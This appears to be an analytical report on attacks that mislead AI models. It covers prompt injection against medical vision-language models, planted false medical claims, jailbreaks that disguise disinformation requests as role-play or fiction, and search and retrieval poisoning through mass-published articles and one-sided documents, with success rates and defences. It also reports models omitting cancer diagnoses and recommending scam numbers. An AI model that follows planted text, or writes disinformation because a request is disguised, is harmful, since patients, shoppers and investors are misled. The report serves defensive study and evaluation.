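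| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 |

Clusmann and colleagues use this increase as their attack success rate (though they give 33% for Claude 3 Opus). Lee and colleagues count every unsafe answer, including those the model would have given anyway. By their method, GPT-4o's rate here would be 89% instead of 67%. The two papers' percentages can't be compared without adjusting for this difference.

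Text too faint or too small for a person to notice worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the Claude models. The first column shows that even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers, although the researchers had chosen ones that looked highly suspicious. A hospital would therefore have had good reason not to rely on these models even if there were no risk of attack.

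*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to video, testing four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies. Misleading text in the request reduced the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%, and that of the other three from 65–74% to 21–26%. Misleading text in the video itself lowered accuracy more the longer it stayed on screen. A false notice that there was no bleeding made Gemini miss bleeding in about a quarter of the clips that showed it, and a false notice of bleeding lowered its accuracy on clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%.

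However, a notice that reads "no bleeding" makes a claim rather than giving a hidden command, so a model that accepts it is relying on a false source, as with the false leaflet described earlier.

### False claims without an instruction

Two larger studies isolate this misplaced trust by planting false medical claims with no instruction attached. One is the February 2026 *Lancet Digital Health* study from the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York. It includes the test with altered discharge notes mentioned earlier, and HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that two physicians made the alterations. The team also collected 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* adds that physicians wrote and checked 300 short clinical scenarios. Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's own statement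 gives nine models and over a million prompts, while Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both give 20 models. Dennstädt also reports more than 3.4 million queries.

Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the forum posts. In one note, the false advice was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes in the hospital's statement that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and posts only weakly supports this, because the claims differed as well as the style. The models were probably trained on many corrections of well-known forum myths about garlic or mammograms, but nobody has published a correction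 of a recommendation that two physicians have just made up.

A better test kept the claim the same and changed the words around it. Saying that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim made the models more likely to accept it. Saying that many people believed it reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Most of the persuasive phrasings the team tried either made the models less likely to accept the claim or had little effect.

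The prompts also asked the models to look for incorrect or invented information. A hospital assistant that summarises a note is not normally asked to do this, so it might pass on more errors than the study found. Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while most with more than 30 billion accepted less than 25%, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. One medical model accepted 0%, but only because it declined to answer almost everything.

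The other study, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), is the closest there is to an update of the JAMA experiment on 2026 models. It tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on almost 11,000 multiple-choice medical questions, first without and then with one added false sentence that supported a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models gave wrong answers the second time to 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

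Random variation can explain little of this drop. Yun and colleagues found that models sometimes change their answers when a question is repeated, but in 45.4% of the originally correct cases here, the model switched to the exact option that the false sentence supported. Random changes would have spread over the other wrong options too. Some of the switches may have been reasonable. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the questions and judged that the official answer was still right after the added sentence in only 84.3% of them.

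False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, succeeded 69.5% of the time. This agrees with the Mount Sinai result on senior clinicians and may explain why Lee and colleagues chose invented guidelines for their hardest scenarios. The newest models differed widely. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort abandoned 65.0%, even though Gemini had scored slightly better on the original questions. When models saw a true sentence supporting the right answer alongside false ones for all the wrong options, the average failure rate fell to 18.7%. The 51.5% figure may therefore overstate the influence of an attacker who controls one document among several.

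### When the user wants the falsehood

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six public chatbots would write health disinformation, such as claims that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Each chatbot received 90 requests between 27 and 30 November 2025: 30 direct, 30 asking it to play a character, and 30 presenting the task as fiction. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Grok produced it 54 times, Gemini 58, Copilot 60 and Meta AI 66. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones.

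Goh and colleagues call such disguises jailbreaking, an attempt by the user to get around a model's safeguards, and distinguish it from prompt injection. In jailbreaking, the user wants the false text, and the likely victims are the people who read it later. In the JAMA study, the patient asked an honest question, and the false material reached the model disguised as clinical context or evidence.

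Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused or corrected all 90 requests for disinformation, yet recommended thalidomide in four of five injected conversations. The settings differed, since Modi and colleagues used the public website, which may have extra filters, and five conversations is a very small sample. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a model can learn to decline a request whose purpose is obvious, such as writing that vaccines cause autism. A patient's question that arrives with a convincing fake guideline looks like a request for help, and the model has to detect that the guideline is wrong. A hospital therefore can't learn much about how a chatbot handles planted evidence from its perfect score against disinformation requests.

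### From an unsafe answer to a harmed patient

These studies counted model answers and did not measure injuries, because none of them involved real patients. Whether an answer leads to an injury depends on what it advises and who sees it next.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark by a different team from the JAMA study's, tested 13 open-weight models and separately scored the severity of each answer from 0 to 4. When the injected text was in the user's question, most successful attacks produced answers rated as seriously harmful. With Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, 77.6% of answers scored at least 2 and 65.7% scored at least 3, the level the team treats as serious. When the text was in a retrieved document, 53.1% still scored at least 2, but only 7.8% scored at least 3. Many of the document attacks affected the framing or the citations more than the recommended treatment.

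The absolute rates in that benchmark are probably too high, because another model did the scoring and the team counted its unusable verdicts, more than a quarter of the total, as unsafe. Those verdicts add equally to both rates, so they can't have created the gap between them. A deployer whose assistant reads documents would overestimate the danger to patients if it treated the success rate as a rate of serious harm.

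The harm levels in the JAMA study also leave out whether the patient could act on the advice. Thalidomide, methotrexate and oxycodone normally require a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist could stop a patient from getting them. Anyone can buy red ginseng, which the clinicians rated as a moderate harm for diabetes and high blood pressure because it could delay proper treatment. It was also the recommendation that the models accepted every time and abandoned least often. An attacker who wanted to sell a product rather than injure anyone would choose something like it.

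Clinicians don't always catch errors either, because they tend to accept answers from models that are usually right. Hauke and colleagues cite an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists, which found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases, with no attacker involved.

In their own experiment, Hauke and colleagues hid text in hospital discharge letters, which led Google's open model Gemma 3 to recommend a particular blood pressure drug. The drug never appeared in answers to letters without hidden text. With one form of hidden text, it appeared in 35 of 50 answers, but 30 of the 50 revealed the attack by citing a prescribing note from the institution. With another form, all 50 answers listed the drug as an ordinary option among others of its type, and none mentioned an instruction.

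The injected instructions also made the model leave out diagnoses. In one case, the model named a kidney cancer when given the clean letter but offered only general reassurance when given the altered one. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers for signs of manipulation and flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. A pharmacist can question a prescription for thalidomide, but a reassuring summary gives nobody a reason to check. A clinician who also read the original letter could notice the missing cancer, but people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the letter.

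## A fictitious wristband that chatbots recommended

The attacks on medical advice required access to a patient's browser or a hospital's files, but someone can get chatbots to recommend a product just by publishing on the open web. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, demonstrated this in its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026.

For the programme, a man who works in the trade made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with features that no wristband has, such as "quantum-entanglement sensors". China Media Project, a research group, says he used a program called Liqing, which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. According to Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, the program automatically published fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback. Reporters then asked two chatbots to recommend a smart health bracelet, and both ranked the Apollo-9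 among their top choices.

Accounts differ on how long this took. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says that two models recommended the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were published. China Media Project says that one popular chatbot recommended it soon after publication and several platforms did so three days later. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, says that two models took days to rank it highly. The first chatbot probably changed its answer the same day and the others followed.

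No chatbot would have recommended the invented Apollo-9 without the planted articles, so any recommendation can be attributed to the attack, even without a control condition. But two televised successes aren't enough to calculate the attack's success rate, which also depends on how many chatbots and questions failed to produce a recommendation. The broadcast did not name the two chatbots, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them. CCTV also had reasons to want a dramatic result. China Media Project describes the programme as part of a coordinated official campaign about the dangers of AI, which included a warning about "model poisoning" in the Communist Party's newspaper four days earlier.

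### Why the training data was not involved

The case was source poisoning, which doesn't touch the model's training, although news reports called it "data poisoning". Providers release new models weeks or months apart, so an article published in the morning can't be in the training data of a model that recommends its subject the same afternoon. A search engine can find the article once it indexes the page, and Caixin Global explains that many mainstream chatbots answer from their search results without checking whether the pages are genuine.

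The false answers also disappeared quickly. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, but most chatbots soon said the Apollo-9 was not real. The providers may have blocked the name by hand, or the chatbots' searches may have begun finding news reports about the hoax. Neither would have required retraining. An ordinary false advertisement would last longer, because national television rarely corrects one.

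Two Chinese providers responded to the programme. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, while Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if Alibaba's statement is true, shoppers could still be misled, because a model that reasons correctly from a false product page can recommend a product that doesn't exist.

Some of the coverage also confuses this case with other attacks. China Media Project says that "AI poisoning" works by embedding hidden instructions, but in describing the Apollo-9 articles it mentions only false specifications, reviews and experts. Companies also hide promotional instructions in web pages to influence assistants' memory, but that is a different technique. Caixin Global cites Anthropic's finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model as evidence of the danger of generative engine optimisation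 (GEO). That finding is about training data, so it is little help in estimating how many web pages it takes to promote a wristband.

Because the false answers come from search results, a company that tests a chatbot before buying it can't detect pages published after the test. But it can stop the false answers by excluding those pages from the search, without changing the model. This fix works only while the problem is confined to search results, and planted articles that stay online may end up in the training data of later models.

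### What GEO sellers offer

Liqing's makers sell it as a GEO tool. According to China Media Project, the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping platforms for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about US$520 to US$4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed them a place in the top three on any AI platform. Each question has only three such places, so the provider can keep its promise only if few of its clients compete with each other.

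Estimates of the size of the trade vary too widely to be useful. The research firm iiMedia, cited by The Star, puts China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025. Jungco, citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives 250 million yuan for the same year, which is about 140 times smaller. Caixin Global cites a third firm's forecast that the market will grow by 33% a year to US$7.3 billion in 2031. That growth rate implies about US$1.3 billion for 2025, about a quarter of iiMedia's figure for China alone. The firms must be counting different things, and some may include ordinary marketing relabelled as GEO.

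Much of what GEO firms do is ordinary publicity. A manufacturer that rewrites its product pages so that software can read the specifications easily helps chatbots answer correctly. Inventing a product, or a customer who praises it, is fabrication. The Star describes a case between the two, in which a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. During those months, several AI assistants listed the manufacturer first when users asked for recommended boiler brands. The firm used AI to generate articles around the target keywords and posted them from thousands of accounts.

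This company exists and may make good boilers, so a fact-checker might find nothing false in the articles. The GEO firm fabricated the impression that thousands of separate people had recommended the same brand. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited by Caixin Global, says a model cannot reliably tell whether agreement between websites reflects a real consensus. A shopper who reads only the chatbot's answer doesn't see the similar wording or empty profiles that a person might notice after reading 20 of these articles.

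The Star draws the line between rewriting authentic articles and mass-producing false or low-quality reviews. That standard is reasonable for the text itself, but it wouldn't rule out the boiler campaign if the individual articles are accurate. A better test would also consider whether the client has disguised who is speaking. By that test, a company's praise for its own boilers counts as publicity on its own website, but not when it comes from thousands of apparently unconnected accounts.

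Manipulation directly harms competitors that do not pay for it. A boiler maker with a better product can lose its place on the list even if no one criticizes it, and it may never find out why. The founder of one GEO company told CCTV that businesses all want their rivals to refrain from AI poisoning while doing it themselves. Jungco reports that more than ten GEO firms have signed a pledge to improve the quality of their content and avoid manipulating results. The pledge is voluntary and offers weak protection, since a client who wants manipulation can go to a firm that has not signed.

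### Answers written for investors

GEO vendors also work for companies that want to influence investors. Caixin Global reported in August 2026, citing an executive at a leading GEO firm, that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements. The vendor first records how chatbots answer the questions investors are likely to ask. It then writes material that supports the company's preferred account of its results and places it on platforms that chatbots search. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

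The vendors guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. This figure is a sales promise, not a measured success rate. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, and vendors can't see what each investor receives. But the service could pay for itself at a much lower rate, since 50,000 yuan is a small sum for a listed company whose share price depends on how investors read its results.

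The material can mislead even if every number in it is true. If a company's profit fell while its sales rose, a vendor can publish so many articles about sales that chatbots find little about profit. Some clients use the service to push down negative coverage of themselves, and others use it to plant damaging information about competitors. When a bank's analysts ask an assistant to summarise the news about a company, articles paid for by that company or a rival could therefore slant the summary.

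Caixin Global relays advice to compare several AI tools' answers and to make each tool cite its sources. Comparing tools helps when they search different pages, but several platforms recommended the Apollo-9. Citations are more useful because an investor can use them to check whether a claim about profit comes from the company's filed accounts or an anonymous article.

### False support numbers for real companies

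Scammers have used the same method to impersonate companies. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that their detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi. The scammers publish posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages that contain their own phone numbers. ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) may then present one of those numbers as the company's own. A customer who calls it reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which charges far more than the official fee or, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), asks for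 bank card details.

Many of the planted pages are on government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) explains that scammers break into such sites and add PDF files that the administrators don't notice. Globes reports that AI systems can still read copies of deleted pages in web archives, so deleting a page may not be enough.

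The figure of 374 is the number of brands that scammers targeted. It does not measure how often a customer who asks for a phone number would get a false one. In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells AI security products, described a similar campaign. An assistant gave a scam number as the official Emirates reservations line, and the same number appeared in an answer about booking with British Airways. In other tests, the assistants gave the right number but had drawn on pages that also contained scam numbers, so a count of wrong answers would miss some of the searches that scammers had contaminated.

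Neither Google nor OpenAI treated the problem described in Dark Sourcery as a security flaw. Google replied that its programme for paying outsiders who report vulnerabilities does not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because the researchers' results could not be reproduced consistently. Because the answers vary, it is better to measure how often the false one appears than to rely on one screenshot, but even a rare false answer can do harm. If a chatbot gives the scammer's number in 1% of its answers and 10,000 people ask, about 100 of them will get it. Globes reports that most of the affected companies the researchers contacted also declined responsibility, saying that nobody had breached their systems.

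A single customer can lose a large sum. Couch-Friedman describes a traveller who needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines flight for a group of six. She searched Google for a phone number and reached a man who posed as a Swiss agent and sent her a form with the airline's logo. After she signed it, a merchant with no connection to Swiss tried to charge her card US$4,500. American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped it. Couch-Friedman does not specify whether the number came from an AI summary or an ordinary search result, so the case shows how the fraud works but not whether AI contributed to it. In other cases, she writes, banks and card companies sometimes refund the customer and absorb the loss, though less often than they used to.

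### Podqi's count of risky shops

The company Podqi measured a related risk in September 2026 by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds of questions about online shops, alternative sellers and the brands' regional websites. Podqi counted an answer as risky if it mentioned a site that impersonated a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits or an abandoned web address that a scammer could take over. About 9% of all answers were risky, with rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

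Podqi found that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Out of every 1,000 answers overall, about 51 recommended a risky site, 31 listed one without comment and 8 warned against one. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its risky answers. If the three chatbots gave equal numbers of answers, ChatGPT produced about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and the other two warned users in only about 3% of their risky answers.

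Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it benefits when brands worry about this problem. Its broad definition of risk raises the headline figure, especially because it counts abandoned addresses and answers that warned the shopper. Podqi also wrote the questions, and the results don't show how many real shoppers saw such links or lost money. Antipov reports all of these details except the effect on the headline figure, and adds that the share of risky answers fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. After such a large drop within a month, the 9% average may already be out of date. The drop could reflect improvements by the providers or ordinary variation in what the chatbots' searches find.

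The figure also does not measure planted bias. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that have none, which is a model's own error, and an abandoned address may appear in an answer although nobody planted it there. Scammers can still profit from such mistakes later by registering the address. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a separate finding by the scam-checking service Ask Silver that scammers had cloned the defunct websites of well-known brands to steal bank details, and that ChatGPT recommended the clones. The clones are clearly deliberate, though their builders may have been targeting ordinary search engines as much as chatbots.

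Risky answers were more common for questions about international delivery and regional websites, at 16%, and risky links appeared about twice as often for small brands as for large ones. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. A small company with no regional website has published nothing that would contradict such an answer.

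### The dispute over the Pravda network

A lack of competing sources is also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, drew attention to a propaganda network called Pravda. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the false claims in about 33% of 450 answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues audited four chatbots and published their results in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed.

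The two teams asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard chose only stories that the network had already promoted and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, in a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a user who wanted to spread it, similar to the requests for health disinformation described earlier. The 33% therefore combines answers to people looking for facts with answers to people looking for propaganda, so it can't be used to estimate what an ordinary reader would see.

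The audits' results are closer when only references to sites are counted. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to articles from the Pravda network, while 8% of answers in the other audit referred to Kremlin-linked sites. A link is better evidence of the network's influence than a repeated false claim because it shows that the chatbot's search found the network's own page. The chatbot could have picked up the claim itself from Russian state television or social media.

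The remaining disagreement is about the cause. Some analysts believe the network publishes in bulk to get its articles into the training data. PISM's *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, also describes tampering with training datasets as a growing threat. Alyukov and colleagues found little support for this explanation. They attribute the bad answers to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce and poor sources dominate the search results. When a user asks about a rumour that no newspaper has covered, the propaganda site may be the only one with an answer.

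Their explanation fits the commercial evidence well. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student in AI quoted by The Star, says that chatbots are easiest to manipulate on niche topics, where they have little information to draw on. Landymore recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater, a subject nobody else had written about. In the medical experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models failed far less often when they saw a true statement alongside the false ones. Even a well-known company is vulnerable if the particular fact is hard to find. The traveller who called the fake Swiss agent had first tried the number on her ticket, which was disconnected, and then the airline's online chat, where 47 people were ahead of her.

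But scarcity and manipulation can occur together. Someone wrote the Pravda articles to mislead, so an answer based on them is planted bias even if the search returned them only because it found nothing better. A scammer can look for topics that honest sources don't cover, or create one by inventing a product. Alyukov and colleagues' result is better evidence that the network influences answers only to certain questions than that it failed.

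Both audits also tested models that the providers have since replaced, and newer propaganda campaigns may target chatbots more carefully. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about 100 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. An advertising firm built it after receiving nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. To measure the site's effect on chatbots' answers, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without the site in the chatbots' search results.

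## Slanted documents in a retrieval system

Outside researchers can't add or remove pages in a commercial chatbot's search results, but they can build their own document store and compare a model's answers with and without planted material. Since 2025 several research teams have done this with documents that argue one side of a disputed question, mostly without stating anything false. Their results matter to any organisation whose assistant answers from a collection of files, because a supplier may be able to get a favourable answer without lying.

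### How retrieval ranks passages

An assistant seldom reads a company's files whole. Software cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software then compares it with the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

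similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the closer the score is to 1. The software sorts the passages by score and gives the model only the top few, typically three to five.

Suppose a hospital's buyer asks whether to switch to a new infusion pump. Let q, the vector for that question, be (4, 3), which has length 5. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The store holds three passages about the pump plus two that the pump's manufacturer supplied, and the system retrieves three of the five.

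| Passage | Vector | Similarity | View of the pump | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses found the menus easier (from the manufacturer) | (15, 8) | 0.99 | For | Yes |
| The alarm detected blockages sooner (from the manufacturer) | (12, 5) | 0.97 | For | Yes |
| The battery lasts longer | (3, 4) | 0.96 | For | Yes |
| Each pump costs 40% more | (24, 7) | 0.94 | Against | No |
| Both pumps meet the same safety standard | (8, 15) | 0.91 | Neutral | No |

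The battery passage, for instance, scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Adding the manufacturer's two passages changes what the model receives from one passage for the pump, one against and one neutral to three in favour. All five statements may be true, and nobody has deleted the one about cost, but it no longer reaches the model.

### Three experiments on disputed questions

*FlippedRAG* (2025) found that raising one opinion's share of the top three retrieved passages could change the opinion in the answer. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) extended this from single questions to whole topics. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) assumed an attacker with less access. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targeted the questions surrounding a topic as well as the topic itself.

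| | Topic-FlipRAG | Epistemic Bias Injection | DiscourseFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Up to 40 on each of more than 80 disputed topics | 452 disputed questions, plus two other datasets | 5,843 questions around 40 topics |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B, a 14B DeepSeek model, GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B |
| Planted documents | 5 per topic | 1, 5 or 10 per question | 10 per topic |
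| Measure of stance | 0 (against) to 2 (for) | Polarisation score | 0 (against) to 2 (for) |
| Access assumed | Can alter a few stored documents, and see answers with their sources | Can only publish pages that the system may collect | Can add or edit a few documents in outside sources, and see answers |

In the Topic-FlipRAG experiment, answers moved by 0.49 points on average on the two-point scale. This measure counts movement in either direction. Answers also moved by 0.24 points when nobody had planted anything, because the models are inconsistent, so the planted documents account for only about half of the 0.49 points. In one set of runs, the share of the top three passages that held the opinion the attacker wanted rose from 43% to 70%, or from about 1.3 passages to 2.1.

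Wu and Saxena measure polarisation without relying on people to label passages. They take passages with different opinions on the same question, find the direction in which the passages' vectors vary most, and use each passage's position along that direction as its polarisation score. On 350 passages, the score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with ratings by GPT-5.2. All three models' answers shifted in the planted direction by similar amounts, so GPT-4.1 was no safer than the much smaller Llama. The score has no everyday unit, so it is hard to say how different an answer would look to a reader. At the highest dose, the planted passages displaced 98% of the relevant genuine pages that the system would otherwise have retrieved.

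DiscourseFlip opens with the example of someone who tries to shape opinion about an AI bubble by influencing answers about Microsoft's shares and the dot-com crash. A bank's analyst could ask about either topic without mentioning a bubble. With Llama 3.1 and the retriever that was easiest to influence, the planted documents made 27% of answers more favourable, or 33% less favourable. The average stance moved by 0.17 and 0.26 points respectively, if the paper's percentages are hundredths of a point.

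A stronger retriever, built on Qwen's embedding model, cut the share of affected answers to 12% and 14%, and some of that is noise. In a comparison on the same retriever, Topic-FlipRAG's documents reached the model for only about 1% of questions, yet 4.5% of the answers moved in the wanted direction. Ordinary variation must explain at least 3.5 points of that, so DiscourseFlip's own effect with this retriever was probably 8 to 10%. The paper's reference list also includes "abliterated" versions of both models, altered to refuse less. A commercial assistant might decline to take sides more often.

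### Newer models and checked documents

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 on much newer models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. They asked 210 questions on 42 disputed topics and scored each answer +1 for support, 0 for neutrality and −1 for opposition. For each topic, they added two to seven one-sided documents to roughly 30 already in the store. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and, after resolving doubts and disagreements, judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252. This human check makes the study the best evidence that true statements alone can bias an answer, since Wu and Saxena relied on an automatic fact-checker.

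Opus 4.8 averaged +0.04 with nothing planted, +0.37 with seven supporting documents per topic and −0.33 with seven opposing ones. A shift of a third of a point is equivalent to one answer in three changing from neutral to the planted side. Shifts of this size took fewer than two planted passages among the five the model read. With two planted documents per topic, the average was +0.12 when they were supporting and −0.13 when they were opposing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick moved about as much as Opus or more, while Google's Gemma 4 moved much less when the planted documents were opposing.

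The instructions probably contributed. Yang and colleagues told the models to answer using only the retrieved documents. Companies often do this because it reduces invented answers, but it also stops the model from adding arguments that the documents omit.

### Effects on readers

Gong and colleagues' 2025 study included a test with 54 college students. Half used a system with planted documents and half used a clean one, and afterwards they rated their opinions on a seven-point scale, which the team converted to run from 0 to 1. On whether people should become vegetarian, the group that read answers slanted in favour averaged 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the clean group. On whether humans should colonise space, the group that read answers slanted against it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the clean group. Each difference is about one point on the original seven-point scale. The team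 didn't ask for opinions beforehand, and with 27 students in each group, some of the difference may have existed from the start.

DiscourseFlip measured the opinions of 81 students, in three groups, before and after they asked a retrieval system about Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Opinions hardly changed in the group with a clean system. In the group with planted documents, 52% of the students moved in the direction the attacker wanted, and opinions shifted by an average of 23% on Biden and 24% on James.

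The third group looked for signs of manipulation. Only 22% correctly named the target in the Biden conversations and 7% in the James conversations, and the paper concludes that the manipulation is "largely imperceptible to users". However, another 52% and 41% suspected manipulation of some other person or issue, so in total three-quarters of the group suspected something in the Biden conversations and almost half did in the James conversations. Nobody did the same task with a clean system, so it isn't clear how much of the suspicion came from the answers and how much from being told to look.

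### Why fact-checking misses a slanted selection

A fact-checker would find no false statement in the pump answer, which misleads only by leaving out the cost, much as the supplement reply described only the favourable trials. Wu and Saxena tested this with WikiCheck, a program that compares sentences with Wikipedia. It reached no verdict on about 70% of both planted and genuine sentences. Of the rest, it judged 73 to 79% of the planted sentences true, but only 63% of the genuine ones. A filter based on those verdicts would have removed genuine pages before planted ones. The low score for genuine pages suggests that the program makes many mistakes, partly because it checks sentences out of context.

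Common quality scores for retrieval systems also miss slant. Yang and colleagues point out that these scores measure whether an answer is relevant and agrees with the retrieved passages, so an answer that accurately repeats one-sided passages scores well.

Detecting a slant also requires a standard to compare with, and people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a disputed question. Wu and Saxena avoid the problem by defining bias as the change from what the system would have answered without the planted passages. This works in an experiment, where the researchers have a clean copy of the store, but a hospital that suspects tampering has no such copy. The definition also treats a document planted by an outsider as an attack even if it corrects a one-sided store. That is reasonable if the concern is who controls the answers, but less so if the concern is whether they are fair.

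### What the papers' own countermeasures achieved

Both studies led by Gong tested existing defences and found none sufficient. In the DiscourseFlip experiment, rewording the question before the search reduced the average shift from 19% to 15%, and re-sorting the passages reduced it from 43% to 31% in a separate test. Telling the model to stay neutral on the target topic still left about 60% of the affected answers, because many questions were about related subjects that the instruction didn't cover.

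Wu and Saxena designed a filter called BiasDef. It looks for a similarity score that divides the passages into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and discards the higher-scoring group. On disputed questions it reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 5 to 9, depending on the model, and for more than 70% of the questions it removed every planted passage from the top five. In a store with no planted passages, it also discarded some of the best matches, and the system's score for finding relevant pages fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Wu and Saxena tested the filter only against their own attack.

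Yang and colleagues balance the passages the model sees without trying to identify the planted ones. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 passages as for, against or neutral, and the system gives the model two for, two against and one neutral. With an added instruction to weigh both sides equally, this brought Opus 4.8's average to within 0.04 of zero at every dose. Selection alone reduced the slant by 0.19 to 0.29 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the instruction alone. Choosing passages for variety was less reliable. When the planted documents were opposed, that method let in slightly fewer of them than the balancing rule but left the answers more slanted, because passages can use different words and arguments and still take the same side.

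Balancing works poorly on questions that the evidence has largely settled. Two passages for and two against would give too much of the answer to the few doctors who think a well-tested vaccine is dangerous. Balancing also doesn't suit a choice between five pumps, where there is no single "for" and "against". When the slant was supportive, balancing reduced the planted passages from 1.7 to about 1.2 of the five that the model read, so an outsider could still choose which arguments represent one side.

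### From public pages to a closed company store

These experiments used public material such as Wikipedia or web search results, and the researchers put the planted documents into the store themselves. A hospital's internal files are harder to reach, because an employee or an automatic process must first accept the document. The man who invented the Apollo-9 wristband only had to publish articles and wait for chatbots to find them.

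Yang and colleagues list web crawling, user uploads and automated data feeds as possible ways for slanted documents to enter a retrieval system. Companies also routinely file documents from outsiders, such as a manufacturer's product sheets or the research notes a fund manager sends to a bank. The employee who saves them in the shared folder has done nothing wrong, and the sender may think of them as ordinary marketing.

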